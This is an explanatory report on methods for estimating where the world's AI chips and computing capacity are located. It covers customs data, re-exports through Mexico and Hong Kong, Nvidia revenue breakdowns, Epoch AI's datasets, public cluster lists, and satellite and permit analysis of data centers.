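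The choice of code matters as much for servers. OEC uses code 8471.80 and finds world imports of $35 billion in 2023, up 53 percent in three years. Digitimes, a Taiwanese technology publication, puts US server imports alone at $62 billion in 2024. The difference is more likely to arise because many servers are imported under 8471.50, which OEC's figure leaves out, than because of one year's growth.

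### Chips inside servers

Customs agencies record an imported server as one item under a trade code for computers. The AI chips inside it therefore do not appear in statistics on chip imports, even though they may account for most of the server's value.

*How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, shows how large this gap is for chips of all kinds. The United States uses about a quarter of the world's chips and produces roughly 10 percent, so its net imports should be about 15 percent of the total. World chip exports were around $800 billion in 2023, which would put the US share at $120 billion, but the United States reported importing $40 billion. The other $80 billion presumably arrived inside finished products such as phones, cars and servers.

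The gap is probably larger for AI chips than for chips in general, because American companies buy so many of them in complete servers. An analyst who used only chip codes would undercount AI chips in the United States and overcount them in the countries that assemble servers. Adding the computer codes captures the missing chips, but also many ordinary computer parts, such as those in laptops.

### Taiwan as the starting point

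Tracing chips is easier if the analyst starts from where they are made. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, and Epoch AI's customs work relies on this fact, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report. Whoever makes or buys them, almost all of these chips are exported unless they are used in Taiwan. Taiwan's export records therefore cover nearly the whole supply in one set of statistics, compiled under the same rules. Chips that Chinese companies make in China do not appear in these records, so they need a separate estimate.

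The export figures are very large. Taiwan exported $574.3 billion of goods in the first eight months of 2026, and data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent, as Chatterjee (2026), in *Is Taiwan’s AI engine on fire?*, reports. That comes to about $192 billion. Turning such a sum into chips takes two further inputs:

**AI chips exported = export value × AI hardware's share of that value ÷ export value per AI chip**

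If AI servers made up 80 percent of the $192 billion, and each chip with its share of the server was worth $46,500 (the middle of SemiAnalysis's range for a GB200 rack), the total would be 3.3 million chips. If AI servers made up 60 percent, it would be 2.5 million. The count would be higher if some of the servers had cheaper chips. Estimating computing power also requires knowing the mix of chip models, which the codes do not show.

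A single month of data is a poor basis for such a calculation. In the Federal Reserve staff's monthly series, the value of the world's AI-related imports fell by 17 percent between January and February 2022. A likely reason is the Lunar New Year holiday, which closes many Asian factories.

### Following a chip through Mexico

Taiwan's records give only the first foreign destination, and for many chips that is a factory. According to Digitimes, Taiwanese companies make over 90 percent of the world's servers, and three of the four largest have plants in Mexico. The US tariffs of April 2025 gave them a reason to use those plants more, because servers from Taiwan faced a rate of up to 32 percent, while servers from Mexico could enter duty-free under the North American trade agreement.

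A US customs ruling, reprinted by the tariff-information site TariffLens, describes one such route. The importer's AI server rack holds 18 compute trays with four GPUs each, or 72 GPUs. The trays come from Taiwan. Workers in Mexico install them in a rack with cooling, power and network equipment, using components from China, Taiwan and Vietnam.

Suppose that a company sends the trays for 1,000 such racks to Mexico and then ships the finished racks to a data center in Texas. The 72,000 GPUs cross two borders, and the result depends on how the analyst counts them:

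| Method | GPUs assigned to Mexico | GPUs assigned to the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination of Taiwan's exports | 72,000 | 0 | 72,000 |
| Sum of all imports | 72,000 | 72,000 | 144,000 |
| Each country's imports minus its exports | 0 | 72,000 | 72,000 |

Only the last method gives the right answer. It is harder to apply in practice, because customs data on servers are more useful as dollar values than as GPU counts, and assembly raises those values. If the trays for one rack are worth $2.5 million and the finished rack is worth $3.2 million, Mexico appears to export $700,000 more than it imports. At $44,000 per chip, that difference would be counted as 16 chips that Mexico never had. The analyst has to use a lower value per chip for trays than for racks, or treat Mexico as a transit country and assign its server exports to the places that receive them.

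Timing also causes errors. Trays that reach Mexico in December and leave in February count as Mexican stock at the end of the year. A fixed rule for reassigning Mexico's imports will also produce errors if companies move assembly to another country when tariffs change.

### Re-exports

Hong Kong handles many re-exports, which are goods that leave a country in much the same state as they arrived. United Nations trade data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate customs territories. AEI notes that a chip moving from Hong Kong to the mainland therefore counts as an export, which inflates the total for world trade.

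Estimates of China's chip stock can depend heavily on whether they include Hong Kong. On 27 November, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so the stockpile amounts to about 600,000 H100e, more than the 400,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia officially sold to mainland customers between 2022 and 2025. An estimate that combines Hong Kong with the mainland would count these chips as Chinese, although they were not in use.

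Legal sales to China can also inflate the figures for the United States. EMSNow's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* explains that the 2026 export rules require a US-headquartered laboratory to test the newly permitted chips on US customs territory. A chip packaged in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer therefore enters US import statistics before it leaves again. If all 600,000 H200s had entered the United States in the first half of 2026 and an analyst had not subtracted the re-exports, the analyst's estimate of the US share of the world's new compute in that period would be about five to seven percentage points too high. This assumes world deliveries of 9 to 13 million H100e, the range implied by late-2025 sales figures without and with further growth.

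### Comparing both sides' records

Every shipment between two countries should appear twice, once in the exporter's records and once in the importer's. Analysts call the two sets of records mirror statistics and compare them to find shipments that one side has missed or described differently.

Some difference between one country's export figures and its partner's import figures is normal. Import values usually include freight and insurance, while export values do not. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and the two customs offices may choose different HS codes for the same server. The countries may also record different trading partners, because US import statistics list the country of origin, whereas Taiwan's export statistics list the destination. If US officials decide that a rack assembled in Mexico is still a Taiwanese product, Taiwan records an export to Mexico and the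 United States records an import from Taiwan, so neither entry has a match even though nobody has hidden anything.

Freight costs and timing cannot explain the very large gaps between import and export records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, finds this pattern consistent with smuggling. Where the records conflict, analysts often trust the importer's more, because import taxes give customs officers a reason to inspect arriving goods. A smuggler may also need to hide a shipment from the exporting country but not from the importing one.

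### The AI Chip Imports explorer

Epoch AI released the most detailed attempt to combine these records, the AI Chip Imports explorer, on 27 October 2026 and updated it on 12 November. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the explorer as an open database that uses global customs records and data on domestic production. Lucio Melito and Isabel Juniewicz, who introduced the explorer, used it to calculate that 72 percent of the chips since 2022 went to the United States, about 10 percent to China (including the chips that China makes itself), and the remaining 18 percent or so to all other countries.

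何 reports that the United States received 78 percent of new compute in the first half of 2026, and that China had about 18 percent of the chips by number. Since China had 10 percent of the compute, the average chip there has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere. Weaker models such as the H20 are common in China.

The 78 percent also implies an earlier US share, if the 72 percent covers the whole period from 2022 to June 2026. In that case, between 30 and 38 percent of the compute arrived in the last six months of the period, depending on whether shipments stayed at their late-2025 level or kept growing 2.5-fold a year, and the US share for 2022 to 2025 was 68 or 69 percent. According to 何, Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the United States held about 75 percent of the world's frontier AI capacity at the end of 2025. The two figures may cover different chips, or Epoch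 AI's earlier estimate may include American companies' data centers abroad.

The explorer's figures for China combine imports and domestic production. The import figures depend on how well customs records reveal AI chips and re-exports, while the production figures depend on widely differing estimates of Huawei's output. For a country that makes no AI chips, only the uncertainty about imports applies, but the errors can be larger relative to its stock. Reassigning a cluster of 100,000 H100s from one country to another would barely change the US share but could greatly change the estimate for Malaysia or Norway.

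### Where Nvidia sends its bills

Nvidia's accounts break down revenue by place, but the traditional breakdown uses the customer's billing address, which can be a misleading guide to where the chips went. According to Nvidia's annual report for fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, customers with a billing address in Singapore accounted for 18 percent of revenue, or $23.7 billion. Shipments to Singapore made up less than 2 percent of revenue, or at most $2.6 billion. Nvidia explained that customers used Singapore to centralize their invoicing and almost always had the products shipped elsewhere.

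An analyst who assumed that the billing table showed where goods were shipped would have placed at least $21 billion of goods in the wrong country. Compute made up 78 percent of Nvidia's revenue that year. If it made up the same share of the Singapore invoices, the compute portion of the $21 billion would have paid for nearly 600,000 H100s at $28,000 each.

Shipping destinations are an improvement but do not show where the chips end up. Nvidia often delivers to a company that builds servers, and it books the revenue at that point. A GPU that a Singaporean cloud company orders through a server maker may count as a shipment to Taiwan, even if the finished server goes to Singapore a month later. The 2 percent figure is therefore not an upper limit on the chips in Singapore. It also does not rule out that some of the chips invoiced to Singapore eventually went to China, because shipping records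 cover only the first delivery.

A third option is to assign chips to the country where the customer is headquartered. Nvidia's Colette Kress said in August 2025 that over 99 percent of the data-center compute revenue billed to Singapore was for customers based in the United States. That makes most of the Singapore revenue look far less suspicious, but it doesn't establish where the chips are, because American companies also run data centers in Europe and Asia. A chip can be invoiced in Singapore, delivered first to Taiwan, owned by an American company and installed in Malaysia.

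Disclosures about smaller markets have the same limits. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects that build computing capacity for countries other than the United States, brought in about 15 percent of its data-center revenue in 2025. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia said the main source was customers based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Nvidia did not break the revenue down among these five countries. Companies own most of these projects, and a customer based in one country may have its data center in another.

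### The AI Chip Owners explorer

Epoch AI's AI Chip Owners explorer, launched in April 2026, does not cover where the chips are located, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*. Its definition of ownership is informal. Chips rented from a cloud provider count as the provider's, so the dataset assigns nearly all of the compute that OpenAI and Anthropic use to other owners.

The estimate starts with the number of chips each designer has sold and then assigns them to buyers. This is easy for Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainiums through 2025, because Epoch AI assigns them all to Google and Amazon. Nvidia has many more customers. It has said repeatedly that about half of its data-center revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, and Epoch AI divides that half among them using analysts' estimates. For example, Bloomberg's analysts attributed 19 percent of Nvidia's total revenue to Microsoft. Data-center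 products were about 88 percent of revenue in 2024, and Microsoft presumably bought nothing else, so its share of data-center revenue was about 21 or 22 percent.

Capital spending provides a check on estimates of chip purchases. If Meta had bought 11 percent of Nvidia's data-center products in 2025, the same share as in 2024, the fraction of Meta's capital spending that went to Nvidia would have fallen. Epoch AI considers this implausible during an AI building boom, so it raises its estimate of Meta's 2025 share to about 13 percent.

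Large buyers also get more chips for their money. Let *h* be their share of the market and *d* their discount. The number of chips that they receive per dollar, compared with the market average, is then

**(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)**

If large buyers make up half the market and get a discount of 5 to 10 percent, the factor is 1.03 to 1.06, and Epoch AI multiplies their chip counts by it.

Epoch AI uses power capacity to estimate how many chips CoreWeave, the largest of the newer cloud companies that specialize in AI, had in 2025. CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 GPUs and 360 megawatts a year later, so the 197,000 additional GPUs needed an average of 1,472 watts each, including their share of the servers and network. For 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only megawatts, so Epoch AI calculates the number of chips from this wattage and higher ones for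 Blackwell. It estimates that CoreWeave had about 520,000 GPUs, or 852,000 H100e, at the end of the year, including chips that were still waiting for power. At typical rental prices, the GPUs in operation would have brought in about $4.9 billion in 2025, close to CoreWeave's actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone had about 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total. Adding CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 550,000 H100e, brings the American companies' share to around 78 percent. That is nine or ten percentage points above the 68 to 69 percent that the customs figures imply for chips located in the United States over the same years. American data centers abroad could explain the gap, although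 errors in either dataset could also explain much of it.

The explorer has little information on most other countries. About a quarter of Nvidia's compute belongs to owners that Epoch AI does not track individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies in many countries. Nvidia chips make up two-thirds of the world's AI compute, so the Nvidia chips of these owners are roughly a sixth of the total, about three times as much as Chinese companies own.

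### The Chinese companies' share

According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies held just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, a smaller share than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share has fallen over time. The main parts of the Chinese total are about 400,000 H100e from official Nvidia sales and about 700,000 from Huawei's chips, which Epoch AI assigns entirely to Chinese customers. Together they make up 5.4 percent of the world total of 20.5 million H100e.

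The Nvidia part of the estimate depends on products designed for China under the export rules. Epoch AI assumes that all H20s went to Chinese customers. Nvidia sold about $500 million worth elsewhere, but at $10,000 or more each, that is at most 50,000 chips, or 7,500 H100e. The A800 and H800, the versions of the A100 and H100 that Nvidia sold in China until October 2023, are harder to count because Nvidia never published their revenue. Epoch AI infers their number from China's share of Nvidia's data-center sales, which was 19 percent at the time. Because that share reflects where customers were billed, the estimate is too low if Chinese companies paid for some chips through an office in another country, and too high if foreign companies paid through an office in China.

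Including smuggled chips would add about three percentage points to the 5 percent, by Epoch AI's median estimate. Cambricon's chips are also missing because the explorer covers only five designers, but the company's 2025 sales would add less than 0.2 points.

No comparable estimate exists for the capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, for example, is one of Oracle's AI cloud customers, and the chips it rents are counted as Oracle's. These chips never enter China, so customs records would not list them as shipments to China, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes them. A Chinese company can therefore train a model on thousands of advanced chips that are not included in any of the figures for China.

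## Lists of known AI computing clusters

A cluster list adds up the chips in each country at computing sites that owners, journalists or governments have publicly described. Customs records and company accounts instead track chips from the seller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) introduced a widely used list of about 500 computing sites, which Epoch AI then maintained.

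The TOP500, an earlier list, has ranked supercomputers since 1993 by how fast they solve linear equations with 64-bit numbers. AI developers mostly use 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, which AI chips process far faster. Microsoft's Eagle system is about 27 percent faster than Japan's Fugaku, which has no GPUs, on the TOP500's test, but nearly seven times as fast at 8 bits. Participation is also voluntary, and cloud companies have little reason to interrupt paid work to run the test. Chinese owners stopped submitting systems in 2022, presumably to avoid scrutiny and US sanctions.

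### Building the list

Pilz and colleagues ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows, and also searched country by country. The searches returned more than 20,000 web pages, from which the language model GPT-4o extracted about 2,500 possible clusters. People then checked these. Two Chinese-language analysts searched separately for systems in China and Hong Kong. Other sources included company announcements, papers on AI models and the TOP500. TOP500 entries often give the number of accelerator cores, which can be divided by the number of cores per chip to get the number of chips.

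A system qualifies if its AI chips are on one continuous campus and if, when it started up, it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the largest known system. The threshold was below 1,000 H100e until August 2024 but had reached 2,000 by March 2025, because xAI's Colossus in Memphis had grown to 200,000 chips. A new university cluster of 1,500 H100s would have qualified in July 2024 but not in March 2025. A list built this way therefore understates the chip stocks of countries whose chips are mostly in small clusters.

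Each record has fields for chip type and number, performance, power, owner, location, start date and the strength of the evidence. Epoch AI labels a cluster "existing" if it believes that more than 80 percent of the GPUs are available, and separately rates how likely it is that the cluster exists roughly as described. If an upgrade raises performance by more than 20 percent or replaces most of the chips, Epoch AI adds a new record linked to the old one.

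The full database had 825 entries, and Pilz and colleagues used 470 to calculate the country shares. They dropped 99 that were too small or otherwise ineligible, 92 possible duplicates, 36 that might not be single clusters, 15 with low certainty, and 113 that were still planned.

Some entries that pass these filters have thin evidence behind them. Epoch AI lists a 65,536-chip Oracle cluster as existing but notes that Oracle may only have been advertising how large a cluster it could build. Epoch AI also lists 100,000 H100s at a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, based mostly on rumors and a count of buildings in satellite images.

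Chinese entries are harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) explains that the public version omits the names of Chinese clusters and rounds their numbers to one significant figure, so that owners have less reason to take down the original pages. Rounding can change a cluster's listed size by a third, since 14,900 chips becomes 10,000 and 15,000 becomes 20,000. Pilz and colleagues add that Chinese web pages cited in earlier reports had been deleted or replaced with malware.

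### The snapshot of March 2025

In March 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the listed computing power and China about 15 percent, measured in 16-bit operations per second. The US systems totaled 850,000 H100 equivalents, the Chinese systems 110,000 and the EU systems 50,000. Pilz and colleagues write that the US total was almost nine times China's, but the ratio is 7.7 by their H100-equivalent figures and 4.8 by their 16-bit figures (910 and 190 quintillion operations per second).

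Much of the difference between the last two ratios comes from the conversion to H100e. Where a system has no 8-bit rating, the conversion divides its 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, which gives about half as many H100e as comparing both at 16 bits. China's 190 quintillion operations per second would be about 96,000 H100e if every system lacked an 8-bit rating and about 190,000 if every system ran twice as fast at 8 bits. The published 110,000 is close to the lower figure, so most of the Chinese capacity probably had no 8-bit rating.

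These totals are now far out of date. Epoch AI has since estimated that a single site in Memphis, Colossus 2, has 1,475,000 H100e, more than all the listed American systems combined had in March 2025. But a later policy paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace still cites the three-quarters US share, dated May 2025.

### From listed shares to national shares

Pilz and colleagues estimate that the list covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Its operational systems had about 1.2 million chips, while public estimates of production added up to between 9.6 and 13.1 million. To get from the list to a country's true capacity, an analyst divides by coverage:

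**national capacity = listed capacity ÷ share of the country's capacity that the list covers**

Countries' shares of a list match their shares of the world's chips only if the list covers the same fraction of each country's chips. Otherwise, the shares are wrong even when every entry is correct. For example, suppose country A has 80,000 chips and country B has 20,000. A list that covers 20 percent of A's chips and 10 percent of B's contains 16,000 and 2,000. B's share of the list is about 11 percent, although it has 20 percent of the two countries' chips.

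Coverage anywhere within the 10 to 20 percent range would be enough to change the 2025 result considerably:

| Assumed coverage | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 75% | 15% |
| 10% in China, 20% elsewhere | 65% | 26% |
| 20% in China, 10% elsewhere | 81% | 8% |

Pilz and colleagues could compare the list with a national total only for China, using one published by the market research firm IDC. The list covered 10 percent of IDC's total at the end of 2023 and 20 percent a year later. China's listed capacity grew 3.5-fold in that year while IDC's total grew 1.7-fold, and better coverage explains the difference. A similar change in coverage may explain why China's share of listed capacity rose from about 20 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in early 2022. Pilz and colleagues are unsure whether that rise was real.

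A comparison by company gives a very different result. The list contained about 330,000 of the 1.6 to 1.9 million chips that public reports attributed to six American companies, or 17 to 21 percent. For ByteDance and Tencent, it contained about 8,000 of 540,000, or 1.5 percent. If these rates held for each country as a whole, China would have more computing power than the United States, which the sales figures rule out. The company comparison misses many Chinese clusters because their entries give performance but not chips. The IDC comparison is a better guide to the list's coverage of China, though it depends on one firm's estimate.

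Epoch AI's later customs-based figures of 72 percent for the United States and about 10 percent for China suggest that the list was roughly right about the United States and somewhat too high for China. However, those figures cover chips delivered since 2022 rather than the stock in March 2025.

### Secret and private clusters

Chinese owners have reasons not to disclose their clusters. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to US sanctions on the companies and centers involved, and owners of smuggled chips have even more reason for secrecy. When Chinese sources do publish figures, they sometimes give one total for several campuses, count server racks instead of chips, or report performance without specifying the number format.

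The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* uses Epoch AI's list for its lower bound for China. The Chinese series rises by only 3 percent between December 2024 and July 2025, while the US series rises by 52 percent. The small Chinese increase is more likely to reflect missing information than a halt in construction, because the series has no Chinese values for the six months in between.

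American companies also hide a great deal. A company may publicize its largest cluster but not its smaller ones, and Google has little reason to advertise chips it does not sell. The list covered less than 4 percent of Google's TPUs, 8,000 of the 170,000 H100s it reportedly acquired in 2024, and none of Apple's estimated 180,000. Most of these chips are probably in the United States, so leaving them out lowers the US share and offsets some of the effect of Chinese secrecy. Government laboratories disclose much more, so the list probably overstates the shares of countries where public supercomputers are a large part of the total.

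### Overlapping entries and different filters

Because an upgraded cluster gets a new record, adding up all the records counts some chips twice. This seems to have happened in the Federal Reserve's chart. Its US series rises by about 100 quintillion operations per second in September 2024, when the first 100,000 chips at Colossus started up. In February 2025, when the site reached 200,000 chips, the series rises by another 198 quintillion, which is the rated performance of all 200,000. The first 100,000 chips therefore appear twice and make up about 9 percent of that month's US total.

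Analysts who filtered the database differently got different country shares from it:

| Analysis | Entries used | US share | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues, March 2025 | 470, without planned sites or likely duplicates | 75% | 15% |
| Federal Reserve, December 2024 | Existing sites | 62% | 23% |
| Federal Reserve, July 2025 | Existing sites | 69% | 18% |
| Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* | 482 existing sites | 78% | 11% |

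All four rows measure 16-bit performance. The Federal Reserve's total for China in December 2024 is 2.4 times Pilz and colleagues' total for the end of that year, probably because it includes entries that they filtered out. A total for China is a lower bound only if missing clusters lower it by more than duplicates and exaggerated announcements raise it.

### The 79 million H100-equivalents

Voronoi published a chart that credited ten countries with 496 AI clusters and the computing power of 79 million H100s, and named Epoch AI as the source. The numbers match TRG Datacenters' ranking, *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, whose ten rows add up to 496 clusters and 79.3 million H100 equivalents. That is about four times the computing power of all the AI chips that chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

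The ranking counted planned clusters as if they existed. Adding up the entries that Epoch AI marks as planned gives nearly the same totals:

| Country | H100e in the ranking | H100e of planned entries | Largest planned entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 39.7 million | 38 million | Rumored Meta campus, 20 million, 2030 |
| United Arab Emirates | 23.1 million | 23 million | Abu Dhabi campus, 20 million, 2030 |
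| Saudi Arabia | 7.2 million | 7.2 million | DataVolt campus at Neom, 5.1 million, 2031 |
| South Korea | 5.1 million | 5.1 million | 3-gigawatt site, 5.1 million, 2028 |
| France | 2.4 million | 2.4 million | Fluidstack campus, 1.3 million, 2028 |
| India | 1.2 million | 1.1 million | Reliance site, 1.1 million, 2027 |

Planned sites thus make up about 77 million of the 79 million. The Federal Reserve's data, which separate existing clusters from planned ones, show a similar split. Converted at 16-bit precision, existing clusters totaled about 2 million H100e in July 2025. Including plans through 2030 and excluding China, the total was about 76 million.

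Many of the planned figures are also weak forecasts. Epoch AI rates the Meta campus, which makes up half of the US total, as unlikely to be built as described. The 20 million H100e for Abu Dhabi is a rough conversion from 5 gigawatts of power that assumes chips will be much more efficient by 2030. Smaller entries for the Stargate project add another 1.2 gigawatts in Abu Dhabi, although Epoch AI notes that Stargate is part of the 5-gigawatt campus.

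The order of the countries in the ranking mostly reflected how much construction each had announced. The ranking listed only about 188,000 chips for the United Arab Emirates, so each would have had to equal 123 H100s to reach the country's total, while a leading Nvidia chip of 2025 equaled about 2.5. The count was low because the largest plans gave their power in megawatts but not their number of chips. China had the most clusters, 230, but came seventh with 400,000 H100e because the database had little information about Chinese plans. Voronoi (2025) nevertheless repeated the totals in a second chart, which described the US figure as nearly half of global compute.

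### What the lists are good for

Lists of clusters are much more useful for locating individual clusters than for estimating each country's share of the world total. They can include a cluster's address, owner and tenant, none of which appear in customs data. About half of the 25 largest known AI training runs plausibly match a cluster that Pilz and colleagues found.

Some near-term plans in the database were also accurate. It listed 400,000 Trainium2 chips for Amazon's New Carlisle site in 2025, and Amazon had nearly 500,000 there by October. It listed 1.4 million H100e for Colossus 2 in 2026, close to the later estimate of 1,475,000. These are two of the most successful projects, so we can't infer from them how many others failed. But both entries named the chips and had a completion date within about a year, unlike the plans behind most of the 79 million.

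Epoch AI has since retired the list and refers users to its AI Data Centers database, which began in November 2025 as the Frontier Data Centers Hub. Epoch AI still finds some sites through the old list, and it estimates the size of each site from satellite images and permits. *Largest AI Data Center* reports that the database covered 26 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on 31 March 2026, or 5.2 million of 20.2 million H100e. By September, it covered 44 percent, across 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

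Higher coverage limits how wrong a country's share can be. If a list covers a fraction *c* of the world's capacity and a country has a fraction *s* of the listed capacity, the country's true share must lie between

***c* × *s* and *c* × *s* + (1 − *c*)**

The lower limit assumes that none of the missing capacity is in the country, and the upper limit assumes that all of it is. If a list covers 15 percent of total capacity and 75 percent of the listed capacity is in the country, the country's true share could be from 11 to 96 percent. If the list covers 44 percent instead, the range is 33 to 89 percent. Narrowing the range further requires evidence about the missing sites, such as sales or customs data.

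Another current list, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), separates Nvidia GPUs into deployed, installing and announced, which would have prevented the 79 million error. But it sorts them by owner or operator, so an analyst would still have to find out which country the GPUs are in.

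## Measuring single data centers from satellite images, permits and power equipment

A data center turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the machines that remove the heat usually stand outside the building or on its roof. A satellite image can therefore indicate how much power the computers inside can use. For its AI Data Centers database, the successor to its cluster list, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the cooling equipment, the number of chips from the IT power, and H100 equivalents from the chips. It checks these estimates against permits, grid filings and company statements.

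### Finding and dating a site

Epoch AI starts most searches for data centers with text, including company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other databases. It sometimes finds one site while looking for another, as when it was searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center and found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park. After reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked for freshly cleared land in images of the county and compared the buildings there with Amazon's in Indiana.

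From above, a data center looks much like a warehouse or factory. The researchers tell it apart by its combination of cooling units (boxes with fans on top), a row of backup generators beside the building, and a nearby electrical substation. In China, a building often hides the substation, but the cables coming out are still visible.

Satellite images taken over time show when a data center was built. Free Sentinel-2 images are frequent and detailed enough to show when workers clear the land and put roofs on, but counting the fans on a cooling unit requires commercial images with a resolution of about 30 centimeters per pixel or better. It is harder to tell when the chips start running. For two buildings at Amazon's Indiana campus, Epoch AI assumed that operation would begin five months after the roofs were complete, then added four months because the surrounding equipment was unfinished.

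Errors in these dates can cause large errors in estimated capacity because the database adds whole buildings at once. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the database, records an increase of 255,000 H100e on 1 November 2026 at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas.

### From cooling units to megawatts

Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a unit's capacity depends closely on its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and its floor area. The researchers use these relationships to estimate the capacity of each unit in an image, and then calculate:

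**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**facility power = IT power × peak PUE**

The cooling overhead is greater than 1 because power supplies and lighting also produce heat. Peak PUE is the maximum power of the whole site divided by the maximum power of its computing equipment. It tends to be somewhat higher than the yearly average PUE because cooling takes more electricity on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better evidence. Google's average PUE in 2025 was 1.09.

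An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model gives a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 megawatts by standard industry conversions. The IT power must be lower than the cooling capacity, and is between 175 and 210 megawatts if the peak PUE is 1.2.

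Mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another can make the estimate badly wrong. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers, and the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails at Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips but have no obvious fans outside.

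### Generators, substations and permits

Data centers in the United States normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute the air. The permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. If a site has 50 generators of 3 megawatts, they can supply 150 megawatts. Operators often install enough backup to run the whole site at its peak, so dividing the 150 megawatts by a peak PUE of 1.2 would suggest 125 megawatts of IT power. This method is becoming less reliable because the largest AI data centers increasingly have much less backup capacity than their peak demand.

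Gas turbines also need air permits, and the applications often include blueprints, the number of planned buildings and the owner's name. A search limited to the data center's own state can miss these permits. For Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, xAI put turbines just across the state border in Mississippi, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*.

Substations and grid filings are evidence of how much electricity a site can receive. MISO, which operates the grid in much of the central United States, reported new connections announced in 2024, many for large data centers. Such filings and permits describe plans, which can change. For example, Microsoft paused construction of the second phase of Fairwater in Wisconsin in January 2025. A recent image of installed cooling equipment is better evidence of present capacity, though the resulting estimate is less precise.

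When several kinds of evidence exist, analysts can compare them. Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power for each building at Abilene, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its own models of cooling and chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147.

### From megawatts to chips

Once analysts have an estimate of IT power, they divide it by the power needed per chip:

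**number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip's design power × server overhead × IT overhead)**

The server overhead covers the ordinary processors, memory and other parts in the same server as the AI chips. The IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. For chips from companies other than Nvidia, Epoch AI uses a combined factor of 1.74, taken from Nvidia's GB200 rack. At that factor, a chip with a design power of 1,000 watts needs 1,740 watts of IT power.

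A facility that can draw 100 megawatts and has a peak PUE of 1.2 has 83.3 megawatts of IT power. An H100 needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and network. CoreWeave's disclosures imply 1.47 kilowatts per GPU added in 2024, and Globaia, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists 17.3 megawatts for an Atlanta site equivalent to 11,470 H100s, or 1.51 kilowatts each. For the newer B300, recent additions at Abilene and at Meta's Aiken site imply 2.0 to 2.2 kilowatts. The table uses 2.1 for the B300, and its figures for the other two chips come from Epoch AI's entries for sites that use them.

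| Chip filling the facility | IT power per chip | Number of chips | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1.50 kW | 55,600 | 56,000 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2.10 kW | 39,700 | 99,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | 1.67 kW | 49,900 | 116,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 1.54 kW | 54,100 | 41,000 |

Assuming B300s instead of H100s lowers the estimated number of chips by 29 percent but raises the estimated computing power by nearly 80 percent. Across all four chips, the estimated computing power of the same building varies by a factor of 2.8. The PUE has a much smaller effect, since using 1.4 instead of 1.2 would lower every result by 14 percent.

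A rougher rule is that a site draws twice the design power of its AI chips. That is 1.4 kilowatts of site power per H100 instead of 1.8, so the facility would hold about 71,000 H100s. The power per chip is probably lower because the rule describes typical consumption, while the calculation above uses maximum capacity. Epoch AI estimates average consumption at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, and 1.4 is 78 percent of 1.8. An analyst who starts from metered electricity use should therefore assume less power per chip than one who starts from a permit.

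Analysts seldom know which chips a building contains. Epoch AI usually infers them from what the owner was buying, assuming that chips start running a quarter after their sale. For example, it assumes that a Google site that opened in early 2026 has a mix of TPUv6e and TPUv7 chips, and that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 has B200s. Some of the purchase estimates, particularly for xAI and Amazon, come partly from data-center analysis, so Epoch AI leaves out those parts to avoid circular reasoning.

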